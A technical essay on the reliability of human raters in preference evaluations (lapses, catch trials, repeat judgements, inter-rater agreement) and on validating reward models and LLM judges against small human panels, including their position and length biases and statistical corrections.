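The power formula assumes that every judgement depends on the outputs. However, raters sometimes press a button without reading, and sometimes read both outputs carefully but give a different answer three days later. Psychophysicists look for these problems by including trials with a known answer and by repeating trials.

### What a lapse costs

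A lapse is a response that a person makes without regard to the stimuli, through inattention or a slip. Suppose a rater lapses on a share λ of trials and picks either output with equal probability when this happens. If the rater would otherwise choose model A with probability p, then

observed p = λ/2 + (1 − λ)p.

With a true win rate p of 0.60 and a lapse rate λ of 0.10, the observed win rate is 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.59, so the preference margin falls from 0.10 to 0.09. Lapses multiply the margin by 1 − λ, so the number of judgements needed for 90% power rises by a factor of 1/0.9², or about 23%, from 263 to 325. A researcher who knows λ can divide the observed margin by 0.9 to recover the true margin, but this also widens the error bars and doesn't restore the lost power.

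Lapses shrink large leads most on the Elo scale. With 10% lapses, a true lead of 70 points is measured as 63, but a true lead of 798 points (a 99% win rate) is measured as 481. The measured lead cannot exceed 511 points, because even a model that should win every vote would win only 95% of them.

Guessing by undecided raters shrinks the margin in the same way, but it happens mostly on close pairs, whereas lapses affect easy and hard pairs alike.

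### The lapse term in a fitted curve

In a psychophysical experiment, accuracy should approach 100% as the difference between the stimuli grows, so errors on very easy trials point to lapses. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (May and Solomon, 2013) explains why the fitted curve needs a lapse term. Without it, the curve assigns almost zero probability to an error on an easy trial. The fitting procedure then flattens the whole curve to make that one error more probable, and the observer seems much less sensitive to changes in the stimulus.

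May and Solomon refitted published data on how well people see differences in contrast. In the most extreme case, allowing a lapse rate of about 6% raised the slope parameter of one observer's curve from 1.21 to 6.70 and lowered the estimated threshold by 39%. Many of the experiments had no trials easy enough to show whether the observer ever lapsed.

Papers define the lapse rate differently. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* defines it as the drop in the curve's ceiling, which the fit caps at 0.1. Guesses during lapses are right half the time, so a drop of 0.1 means the observer lapsed on 20% of trials.

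A fitted lapse rate can also include more than inattention. In *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, some listeners could not do the task even with the largest difference in pitch, so the fit allowed lapse rates of up to about 60%. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however large the difference became, and attributes even these to exploration, in which an observer tries out other answers.

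Preference data have no such ceiling. If the best model beats the worst in 95% of votes, the other 5% could come from raters lapsing and guessing on 10% of trials, from prompts on which the worst model did better, or from raters who like the worst model's style. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the lapse rate from catch trials.

### Catch trials and practice

A catch trial is one that any attentive person should get right. *Psychophysics with children* included 16 of them, and most participants made no errors. It treats one error in 16 as a lapse rate of 12.5%, twice the error rate, because a guess is right half the time. Sixteen trials give only a rough estimate of the lapse rate, since someone who lapses on 10% of trials would still get all 16 right 44% of the time.

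In a side-by-side comparison, a catch trial might pair a sound answer with an answer to a different question. Excluding anyone who makes a mistake on five such trials would let through only 3% of raters who press buttons at random, but it would also exclude 23% of raters who lapse on just 10% of trials. Using ten catch trials and allowing up to two mistakes would let through about 5% of the random responders and exclude only 1% of the others.

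*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. This figure combines several problems, so it is not a lapse rate.

Another kind of catch trial shows the same output twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 5. They rated overall similarity on one day, then similarity of meaning and of form the next. Each person's set included two pairs of identical responses. Of the 48 ratings of these pairs, 46 were 5 and the other two were 4.

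Identical pairs are good attention checks for similarity ratings and for preference tasks with a tie button. In forced-choice tasks, identical pairs have no right answer, so they measure side bias instead.

Practice reduces errors by raters who pay attention but misunderstand the task. Xu and colleagues gave every participant practice examples on the same screen as the real trials. After each choice, participants saw the intended answer and a short explanation, for instance that they should judge texture and not content. This feedback is reasonable when raters are judging one defined quality, but in a test of overall preference it would teach them to share the researcher's taste.

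### Two sets of real photographs

Xu and colleagues included two sets of real photographs to check for biased judging, but they do not report how often participants preferred one set to the other. The ten image sources form 45 pairs, so about 107 of the 4,800 trials would have compared the two real sets. If ties were as common as in one pair of generators, where 44 of 102 responses were ties, about 61 votes for one set or the other would remain. One set would then need about 63% of those votes for the imbalance to be distinguishable from chance.

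Even a perfect split would not show that participants were careful, because people who pressed Left and Right at random would also divide their votes evenly. The check can reveal a systematic preference for one set, such as one caused by a difference in how the researchers had processed the images. The real sets' clear lead over the generators is better evidence of attention, because random responses would not produce it.

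Xu and colleagues excluded no participants, so the reliability of their results does not depend on whom they kept. They split the 24 participants into two random groups of 12, ranked the sources separately in each group, and repeated this 2,000 times. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.917, which implies about 0.957 for two groups of 24. Another group of similar people would therefore probably produce nearly the same ranking. Individual participants could still be inconsistent, because each source appeared in about 960 trials, over which much of the inconsistency would average out.

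### Asking the same rater again

Only repeated trials show whether individuals are consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants who returned after three days judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. The results depended on how strong the original preference was:

| Original answer | Preferred the same response again | 95% interval | Implied chance of choosing the favourite |
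|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 41–77% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 61–87% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 57–79% | 80% |

The last column assumes that a rater has a favourite in each pair and chooses it with probability q on each occasion. Two answers to the same pair then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Raters who choose their favourite four times out of five (q = 0.80) would therefore give the same answer twice 68% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

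The gap between slight and strong preferences is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22, so it could be due to chance. Of the 673 judgements that favoured one response, the researchers still used only the 291 strong preferences to train and test their reward model. That decision has some independent support from HelpSteer2-Preference, where order seemed to affect mainly the slight preferences.

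Each of the 75 original answers favoured one response, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time. In some of the 24 changes, participants may therefore have lost their preference rather than reversed it.

Qiu and colleagues showed each person three pairs twice, with the two responses swapped the second time and at least 12 other items in between. People gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. These raters look steadier than those in the memory study, but they saw the repeated pairs in the same session and may have remembered some of their answers. Similarity may also be easier to judge than preference.

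A rater who always presses the left button would seem perfectly consistent if repeated pairs kept the same positions, but would contradict themselves every time if the positions were reversed. Reversing half of the repeated pairs lets a researcher separate side bias from other inconsistency.

### Disagreement between raters

Two raters can disagree because they have different tastes or because one of them would have answered differently on another day. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. At least three experts, from a pool of 16 with master's degrees or higher, judged each pair.

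Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs of reports. Random choices would give 50% and 25%. Fleiss' kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.428. It was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.503) than on the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the experts' choices harder than choosing between a good report and a bad one.

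These figures do not show how much of the disagreement is about taste, because the experts did not judge any pair twice. Suppose each expert has a favourite in every pair but sometimes picks the other report. The observed 71.4% is then compatible with very different situations:

| How often an expert would repeat their own choice | How often two experts have the same favourite |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71% |
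| 90% | 77% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 71% | 100% |

If experts repeated their own choices only 71% of the time, they could all have the same tastes. This rate is plausible, since participants in the memory study repeated theirs 68% of the time, though on a different task. What a developer should do next depends on whether the experts are inconsistent or have different tastes. If they share a favourite but choose inconsistently, more judgements from the same people will identify it. If their favourites differ, more judgements will only measure the split more precisely, and a majority label will override the minority every time. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for models trained on the labels, but whether it is one also depends on why the experts disagree.

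Raters in the similarity study were most consistent with themselves about meaning, repeating 19 of 24 ratings exactly, but they agreed with one another least about it, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329, compared with 0.606 for form. With so few repeats this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with each rater having a fairly stable idea of what counts as the same meaning, and with that idea differing between raters.

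### Whether annotations are preferences

Inconsistency could also mean that a rater had no preference to begin with, although training on human judgements assumes one. The case that Ghafouri and colleagues make against this assumption runs roughly as follows:

1. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.
2. They do this most on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, which alignment work increasingly asks.
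3. A real preference should survive irrelevant changes, such as a different day or an equivalent wording.
4. In two published data sets, many responses do not survive such changes.
5. Developers should therefore test whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them.

The first premise has long-standing support. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. They also cite experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating.

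The third premise needs more care, because a weak preference also produces inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a real, if weak, preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They want to distinguish this from having no preference, but two answers per pair are not enough to do so. Raters would agree with themselves on 68% of pairs if they chose their favourite 80% of the time on every pair, or if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Asking three times would not help, since raters would give three identical answers on 52% of pairs in both cases. With four answers the cases begin to differ, with two–two splits on 15% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second.

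The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. PRISM, one of the data sets, contains people's scores for chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had scored very similar material twice, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of them. But the two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136, and people can reasonably give different replies different scores. The strictest set, in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same, has 44 cases. In one of these, a person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

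The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning responses with no preference behind them. These were all greetings, similar routine exchanges or factual questions. None of the four value-laden cases were included, which seems to count against the second premise. However, the researchers classified cases as non-attitudes partly because they could not think of a reason to prefer one score over another, so greetings were almost certain to be included. The classification therefore cannot show which topics produce the most non-attitudes.

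The other data set is *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to a chatbot would be. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

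A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, though, and raters may have disagreed. Their ratings of the two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so many of them seem to have thought the wording mattered.

### Filtering and minority views

In the best-known result from *PluriHarms*, removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. This measure does not use repeated answers to the same prompt.

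This measure counts people as consistent if they give every privacy request about the same score. It counts someone who gives a harmless privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 as inconsistent, even if they would repeat both scores exactly the next day. The measure may therefore partly reflect whether people judge by topic or by the details of each request.

To calculate the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority view. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed label when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some labels might change with any smaller pool, but the researchers do not report how many would change with a random half. Chance matters a great deal with five raters. If 60% of people consider a prompt harmful, the majority of a random five will disagree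 32% of the time.

The less consistent half also rated requests as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. This is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes it as the shift caused by filtering. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The direction of the shift matters more than its size, because filtering removes disproportionately many permissive raters and leaves a stricter panel.

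One could object that filtering can discard real minority views. Suppose 80 of 100 raters find a joke harmless and 20 find it offensive. The majority rarely think twice and would repeat their answer 90% of the time, while the minority reconsider the joke each time and would repeat theirs 62% of the time. If these rates hold for similar jokes, a rule that keeps raters who repeat at least three of four answers would retain about 76 of the majority and 10 of the minority. The minority's share would fall from 20% to 12%.

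*PluriHarms* offers some evidence for this reply. It treats disagreement about harm as a difference in perspective, and models tailored to individual raters predicted their ratings better than models of the consensus did. If the ratings were pure noise, knowing who gave them would not improve the predictions. But a tailored model could also predict better by learning that one person gives higher scores than another, which is little evidence of their views on particular requests.

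Ghafouri and colleagues accept that filtering may remove valid responses along with noise, and they leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They found that traits such as age, race and politics explained little of the inconsistency. Filtering would therefore probably not remove one demographic group, but it could still remove people who share an opinion.

Giving inconsistent raters less weight is less drastic than excluding them, and publishing the labels with and without the filter lets readers see what it changed. Both weighting and exclusion need a better measure of consistency than variation within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20 repeats, the margin of error for one person's consistency is about 20 percentage points, which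 is too wide to justify excluding any but the most erratic raters. A rater who judges only 40 pairs would get two or three repeats at the recommended rate. Fifty such raters would provide at least 100 repeats, enough to estimate the whole panel's consistency to within about nine percentage points.

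## Learned scorers checked against small human panels

Small human panels also serve as the reference for learned scorers, which may then judge thousands of outputs that no person sees. These scorers include reward models, quality predictors trained on ratings such as mean opinion scores for speech, and LLM judges. An LLM judge needs no special training because the developer writes a prompt telling a general-purpose language model how to rate or compare outputs. Some LLM judges also accept images or sound.

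To check a learned scorer, developers usually have a few people label several dozen items and take the majority label for each. They then publish the percentage of items on which the scorer agrees with the majority.

### Forty-four matches in 50 pairs

In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to help people through panic attacks. They trained it partly on the preferences of GPT-4o, which played a client in the middle of an attack and rated the chatbot's candidate replies for empathy and directiveness. To check these preferences, three experts each chose the more appropriate reply in 50 pairs. The experts' majority choice matched GPT-4o's on 44 of the 50 pairs (88%).

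The 95% interval for 44 out of 50 is about 76% to 94%. It accounts only for chance in which pairs were sampled. Three different experts might have produced different majorities, so the full uncertainty is larger.

GPT-4o scored up to ten candidate replies at a time, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, so the pairs were probably easier to judge than average. Such pairs are suitable for checking the training data, which consisted of them, but the 88% doesn't show how well GPT-4o would separate two good replies.

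The choice of panel also matters when checking a scorer. In a later test of the finished chatbot, three people with clinical backgrounds preferred it to GPT-4o in 66% of comparisons and preferred GPT-4o in 30%. Three people who had experienced panic or anxiety disorders split almost evenly, 41.7% to 42.3%. Agreement with experts is therefore weak evidence that a scorer reflects what the chatbot's intended users want.

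*RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had an even smaller sample. It tested how well language models write the "related work" section of a scientific paper, with GPT-5.5 rating the writing quality from 1 to 5. Six graduate students compared 30 pairs of sections, and GPT-5.5 agreed with their majority on 11 of the 17 pairs that counted as decisive (65%). The 95% interval runs from about 41% to 83%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and a very good judge.

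### The ceiling set by the raters

An agreement of 65% or 88% means little until we know how often a perfect scorer would agree with the same panel. Suppose every pair has a better output, meaning the one that most people in a large population of raters would choose. Each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the other raters. As with one rater's repeated answers, two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 58% if q is 0.7. The majority of three raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

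P(majority is right) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78%.

If the panel's majority picked the better output on 78% of pairs, a scorer that always picked the better output would match the majority on only those pairs. The panel's mistakes on the other 22% would be counted as the scorer's.

| Each rater picks the better output | Two raters agree | A perfect scorer matches a three-rater majority | A scorer no better than one rater matches it |
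|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 65% | 53% |
| 70% | 58% | 78% | 61% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% | 97% | 88% |

Very different scorers can have the same agreement rate. Suppose a scorer matches the majority of a three-rater panel on 67% of pairs. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the scorer is right on about 80% of pairs, slightly more than the panel majority. If each rater is right 90% of the time, the scorer is right on only 68%, far less than a single rater.

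In the panic study, Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.415 among the three experts. If the experts chose the first and second reply about equally often, two experts agreed on about 71% of pairs, which implies a q of 82%. A perfect scorer would then match the experts' majority on 92% of pairs, and a scorer no better than one expert would match it on 77%. Both figures are within the interval of 76% to 94%.

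Lee and colleagues also report that AC2 rose slightly, to 0.438, when they added GPT-4o as a fourth rater. They count this as further support, but it looks more like a warning. If GPT-4o's six mismatches had fallen on pairs that split the experts two to one, AC2 would have risen to about 0.52. The smaller rise implies that nearly all six fell on pairs where the three experts were unanimous, and label noise is unlikely to explain those mismatches.

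The ceiling calculation assumes that raters make independent errors. If they all favour longer answers, a scorer with the same bias will match their mistakes as well as their sound judgements and can exceed the ceiling. A high figure is then evidence of agreement with the panel rather than of accuracy.

Some studies treat the accuracy of individual people as the upper limit for a scorer, which is too low. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked two new annotators to do the same tasks as their audio judges and treated the annotators' accuracy as a realistic upper bound. On 200 pairs of synthetic speech recordings, the annotators matched the existing labels 71% of the time, while a quality predictor called MOSANET+ matched them 85% of the time. The labels came from ratings averaged over many listeners, which contain less noise than one person's answer, so a good scorer can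 match the labels more often than a person does.

### Dropping ties and hard pairs

Most agreement figures leave out some of the pairs. In *RWGBench*, GPT-5.5 agreed with the students on all five pairs where at least three-quarters of the non-tie votes went the same way. The summary table reports this as 100%, while the result for all decisive pairs, 11 out of 17, appears in the text. On the 12 decisive pairs with weaker consensus, GPT-5.5 agreed with the students on six, which is what guessing would give on average. Five out of five is also weak evidence, since the interval for the agreement rate starts at about 57%.

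If we count each of the 13 non-decisive pairs as half right, agreement over all 30 pairs is 58%. Xie and colleagues filter the pairs in several other ways for their other metrics, such as keeping only those whose metric scores differ most. With so many small subsets, some would probably show high agreement by chance. They describe the human study as supplementary.

The researchers also compared GPT-5.5's ratings with those of Claude and Gemini. Claude ordered 95.3% of pairs the same way as GPT-5.5, and Gemini 93.4%, but these figures exclude every pair to which either model in the comparison gave equal scores, leaving 62% and 55% of the pairs. If each excluded pair counts as half an agreement, the figures fall to 78% and 74%. They measure only agreement between models, which could result from a shared bias.

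Excluding ties is reasonable if the scorer will also be allowed to abstain in use, but misleading if the developer needs a decision on every pair. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined the second case using best-of-n selection, in which a program generates several answers to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. Its agreement with the reference was 67.6% on untied pairs but 55.2% across all pairs when a tie counted as half right.

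Direct comparisons between two answers recovered much of the information missing from GPT-5's separate scores. In a separate set of 7,000 pairs, switching to direct comparison reduced the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised agreement with the reference, counting ties as half, from 60.5% to 80.6%. When the separate scores were equal but the reference ranked one answer higher, the direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. For this judge, equal scores mostly reflected a coarse scale. Similarly, human annotators often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally helpful.

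Two things limit the result. The set included 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made both methods look better. The reference labels were scores that came with the data, not votes from a new human panel.

### Judging single outputs and ranking systems

A scorer can be poor at judging individual pairs and still rank two models correctly, because random errors average out. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 70% of prompts, and a scorer picks the better answer only 60% of the time, with no bias towards either model. It will then choose A on about 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of prompts. Over 2,000 prompts, that margin puts A first almost every time.

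A scorer can also be far more accurate than the first one and still get the ranking wrong. Suppose A is better on 52% of prompts and the scorer is right on 90% of all prompts, but all its mistakes favour B because B writes longer answers. A then wins only 42% of the comparisons, so the scorer ranks B higher.

Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio was strong at ranking systems but weak at individual judgements, though they tested these on different tasks. Its ranking of chatbots from spoken versions of Arena answers correlated with the human ranking at up to 0.93. When it judged single pairs for properties such as pronunciation and speaking rate, it was right 60% of the time with a basic prompt and 67% with the best one, compared with 76% for the human annotators.

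The judges also tended to prefer the longer of two spoken answers that people had called a tie. Manakul and colleagues explain that this bias did little harm to the ranking because it did not favour particular systems. It could favour a new system that gives unusually long answers.

Correlations between rankings also carry considerable uncertainty when only a few systems are ranked. On a second set of tasks, where tone and delivery mattered too, the best judge's ranking of 13 systems correlated at 0.91 with the human ranking. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.97, and the human ranking, based on 508 judgements, also contained errors.

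A correlation over single answers can also mislead if it mixes different prompts. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and scoring all of those answers low raised the judge's overall correlation but does not help in choosing between them. In best-of-four selection, the judge achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. A developer who will use a scorer to pick answers therefore has to test it on answers to one prompt at a time.

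### New outputs and new data

A scorer validated on one set of outputs may do much worse on another. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares scorers of generated images on two collections of human preferences:

| Scorer | Agreement on HPDv3 | Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | 68.1% | 66.0% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 54.0% |
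| GPT-5 as judge | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 76.6% | 75.1% |

The first four scorers are reward models trained on human preferences. HPSv3 and HPDv3 come from the same project, and HPSv3 matched Gemini on HPDv3 but was 15 points behind it on the other collection. The two general-purpose judges each scored less than two points lower on the other collection than on HPDv3. HPDv3's test set has 14,400 human judgements, so random variation in which pairs were sampled explains very little of these gaps. But without knowing how often the raters agreed with each other on each collection, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the scorers.

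Quality predictors for speech show a similar pattern. In the study of audio judges, MOSANET+ was right on 85% of the English pairs but only 62.5% of the Thai pairs.

A learned scorer can also fail when the items being compared are closer in quality. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the researchers tuned an LLM judge on 97 older stories, written by people or by models from around 2023. These stories differed widely in quality, and the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65. The researchers then applied the judge to 60 pairs of stories by newer models, each pair matching a "reasoning" model, trained to work through problems step by step, with an ordinary one. The judge favoured the reasoning model in 59 pairs, while the seven human readers gave it 55% of their votes.

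Those two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a judge's win rate is not on the same scale as a human one, even when the judge is perfect. If readers slightly preferred the reasoning model's story in all 60 pairs, a judge that always picked the readers' favourite would choose it 60 times. The 20 pairs of stories by DeepSeek's models are stronger evidence that the judge and readers disagree. The judge chose the reasoning model in 19 of those pairs, but readers gave it only 43% of their votes.

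The judge may have responded to style, since it rated stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. All five versions of the judge that the researchers tried favoured the reasoning models, so comparing the versions did not reveal the problem.

### Scorers that prefer a position

Side bias can be far stronger in a scorer than in the human data described earlier. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* describes a small network that compares two chatbot replies by reading a language model's internal activity. In the original test, the reply that people preferred always came first, and the network chose it in 94.9% of 8,552 pairs. With the order reversed, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. It chose the first reply in both orders on 75.8% of pairs.

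With the order randomised, this network would have been right 57.1% of the time. Running each pair in both orders and subtracting one score from the other raised its accuracy to 64.7%. The subtraction cancels any fixed bonus for the first position and leaves the part of the score that depends on content.

An earlier check had not revealed the bias toward the first reply. The author had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, but this also happens when a network adds the same large bonus to whichever reply comes first. The bonus was largest after the second of five rounds of training, when accuracy in the fixed-order test also peaked, so the version that scored best on that test was the most biased.

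LLM judges of audio have milder biases on most tasks. On the spoken Arena answers, GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.8% of pairs and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 76.6%. But when GPT-4o-Audio had to pick the faster of two recordings, it chose the second one in both orders on 49.2% of pairs.

Manakul and colleagues also found that the position bias grew as the gap in quality between two recordings narrowed, as Thurstone's model predicts. Suppose a judge's cut-off is 0.3 standard deviations off centre. If one output is better by two standard deviations, the judge picks it 99% of the time in one order and 96% in the other. If it is better by only 0.2, the figures are 69% and 46%. A validation set of easy pairs can therefore fail to reveal a bias that decides many close ones.

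Running every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements, but machine judgements cost little money. If the judge gives only a verdict, the developer can count a pair as a tie when its two verdicts contradict each other, and report how often this happens. Swapping the order removes only position bias, so a bias toward long answers would remain.

### A scorer's worth in human judges

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) rate a validator by the number of people it is equivalent to. They use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, each pair labeled to show which sentence is acceptable. The validator must find the pairs whose label native speakers do not support.

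About 20 people judged each of 348 English sentence pairs. Tang and Qu shuffled the judges 1,000 times, each time taking the first one, three or five as a panel and using the rest as the reference. They tested three language models in the same way, having them either choose between the two sentences or rate each one separately. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of bad labels that a validator (a panel or a model) flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A validator's equivalent panel is the largest panel whose F1 is no higher than the validator's.

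| Validator | Agreement with the other judges' majority | Bad labels found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 0.24 |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 0.33 |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95.3% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 94.0% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 0.25 |

Measured by agreement with the majority, Gemini's choices look better than those of a panel of five people. But only 19 labels (5.5%) were bad, so a program that approved every label without reading the sentences would agree with the majority about 94% of the time. Measured by F1, Gemini did worse than one person, and no validator did better than a single judge, either on these pairs or on a larger set in Quebec French.

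The English estimates are rough because there were few bad labels. The best validator's F1 was 0.08 below that of three people, with an interval from 0.30 below to 0.15 above. Judging grammar also differs from judging overall preference, but agreement can mislead in the same way in a side-by-side evaluation. A scorer that always picks the stronger model will look accurate if that model wins most comparisons.

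Tang and Qu also found that the main validator tended to fail on the same pairs as other language models. They tested ten other models on pairs whose labels people supported. These models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that the validator rejected than on those it accepted. Cleaning the test by removing every rejected pair made it easier for these models, raising their average accuracy by 5.6 points.

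### Tests for replacing a rater

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with three human experts on 1,994 answers to factual questions. The judges and experts saw the correct answer and scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Of these, only 27 also agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better.

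The second requirement matters because correlation does not measure the criterion. A judge that always scores 0.3 points too low can have a nearly perfect correlation and still give many wrong scores. However, the pass mark in the second test is unreliable because it depends on how much agreement varied between pairs of experts, and three experts form only three pairs.

Han and colleagues put four judges in a separate "super-consistent" category because they agreed with the experts unusually well, and suggest that these judges might be oversimplifying. But an accurate judge would also show higher agreement. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a perfect scorer agrees with one rater on 70% of pairs, while two raters agree on only 58%.

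The alternative annotator test turns this comparison into a decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test works like this:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare how well the language model and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well, and the share on which the person does.
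4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the extra cost of human labels.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose ε is 0.1, and the model and the person differ in how well they match the others on 30% of items. With 50 items, the model passes one of these tests only if its share is at least about three points higher than the person's, even before the correction. With 100 items, it can pass with a share about one point lower. A small sample makes the test harder to pass, as it should. When researchers report only an agreement percentage, a small sample carries no such penalty.

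Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten data sets, and on nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Their test requires the same people to label the whole sample, which crowdsourced studies often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, replaces one of them with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement in a panel of three may rise by at most a tenth. If alpha is 0.40 among people, disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.34 in at least 95% of the resamples.

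Across 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35%). The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues used the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, though some of that increase may be luck, because five attempts give a model more chances to pass. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough, and they advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. The readers of the 60 story pairs had an alpha of 0.07, so the test would not suit that panel.

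Passing the test shows that the model can replace one member of a panel, but developers often use it to replace the whole panel. Two human labels can outvote the model's error on a mixed panel. When the model works alone, its errors go uncorrected, and an error that favours one kind of answer will recur on every such item. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of raters when that disagreement matters.

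### Combining machine scores with human votes

Developers do not have to choose between people and a scorer. As Calderon and colleagues note, statisticians have proposed many ways to correct estimates that rely on machine labels. The simplest has the scorer judge every pair and has people judge a random sample of the same pairs:

corrected win rate = scorer's win rate on all pairs + (human win rate − scorer's win rate on the sample).

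Suppose a scorer gives model A a win rate of 62% on 10,000 pairs. People judge 400 of these pairs once each and choose A 56% of the time, while the scorer chooses A on 61% of the same 400. The scorer overstates A's win rate by about five points, and subtracting these from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 57%. This correction removes the scorer's average bias whatever its cause, including a preference for length or a faulty prompt.

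The gain in precision depends on how often the scorer agrees with single human votes. Human votes alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points with 80% agreement, but about 2.8 points with 70% agreement. Adding the scorer improves precision only when agreement is above about 75%.

Giving the scorer less weight when it agrees less often with people avoids this loss. If the two models are closely matched and machine scores are nearly unlimited, the best weight makes n human votes as informative as n/(1 − r²) votes without the scorer, where r is the correlation between the scorer's choices and the human votes. For an agreement rate a, r is about 2a − 1.

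| Agreement with single human votes | Correlation (r) | What 400 human votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 417 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 476 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 625 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,111 |

The raters' consistency limits this gain. If each rater picks the better output 70% of the time, even a perfect scorer agrees with single votes on only 70% of pairs, and its scores make 400 votes as informative as 476. Machine scores can save a great deal of human work on clear-cut tasks, but much less on close matters of taste.

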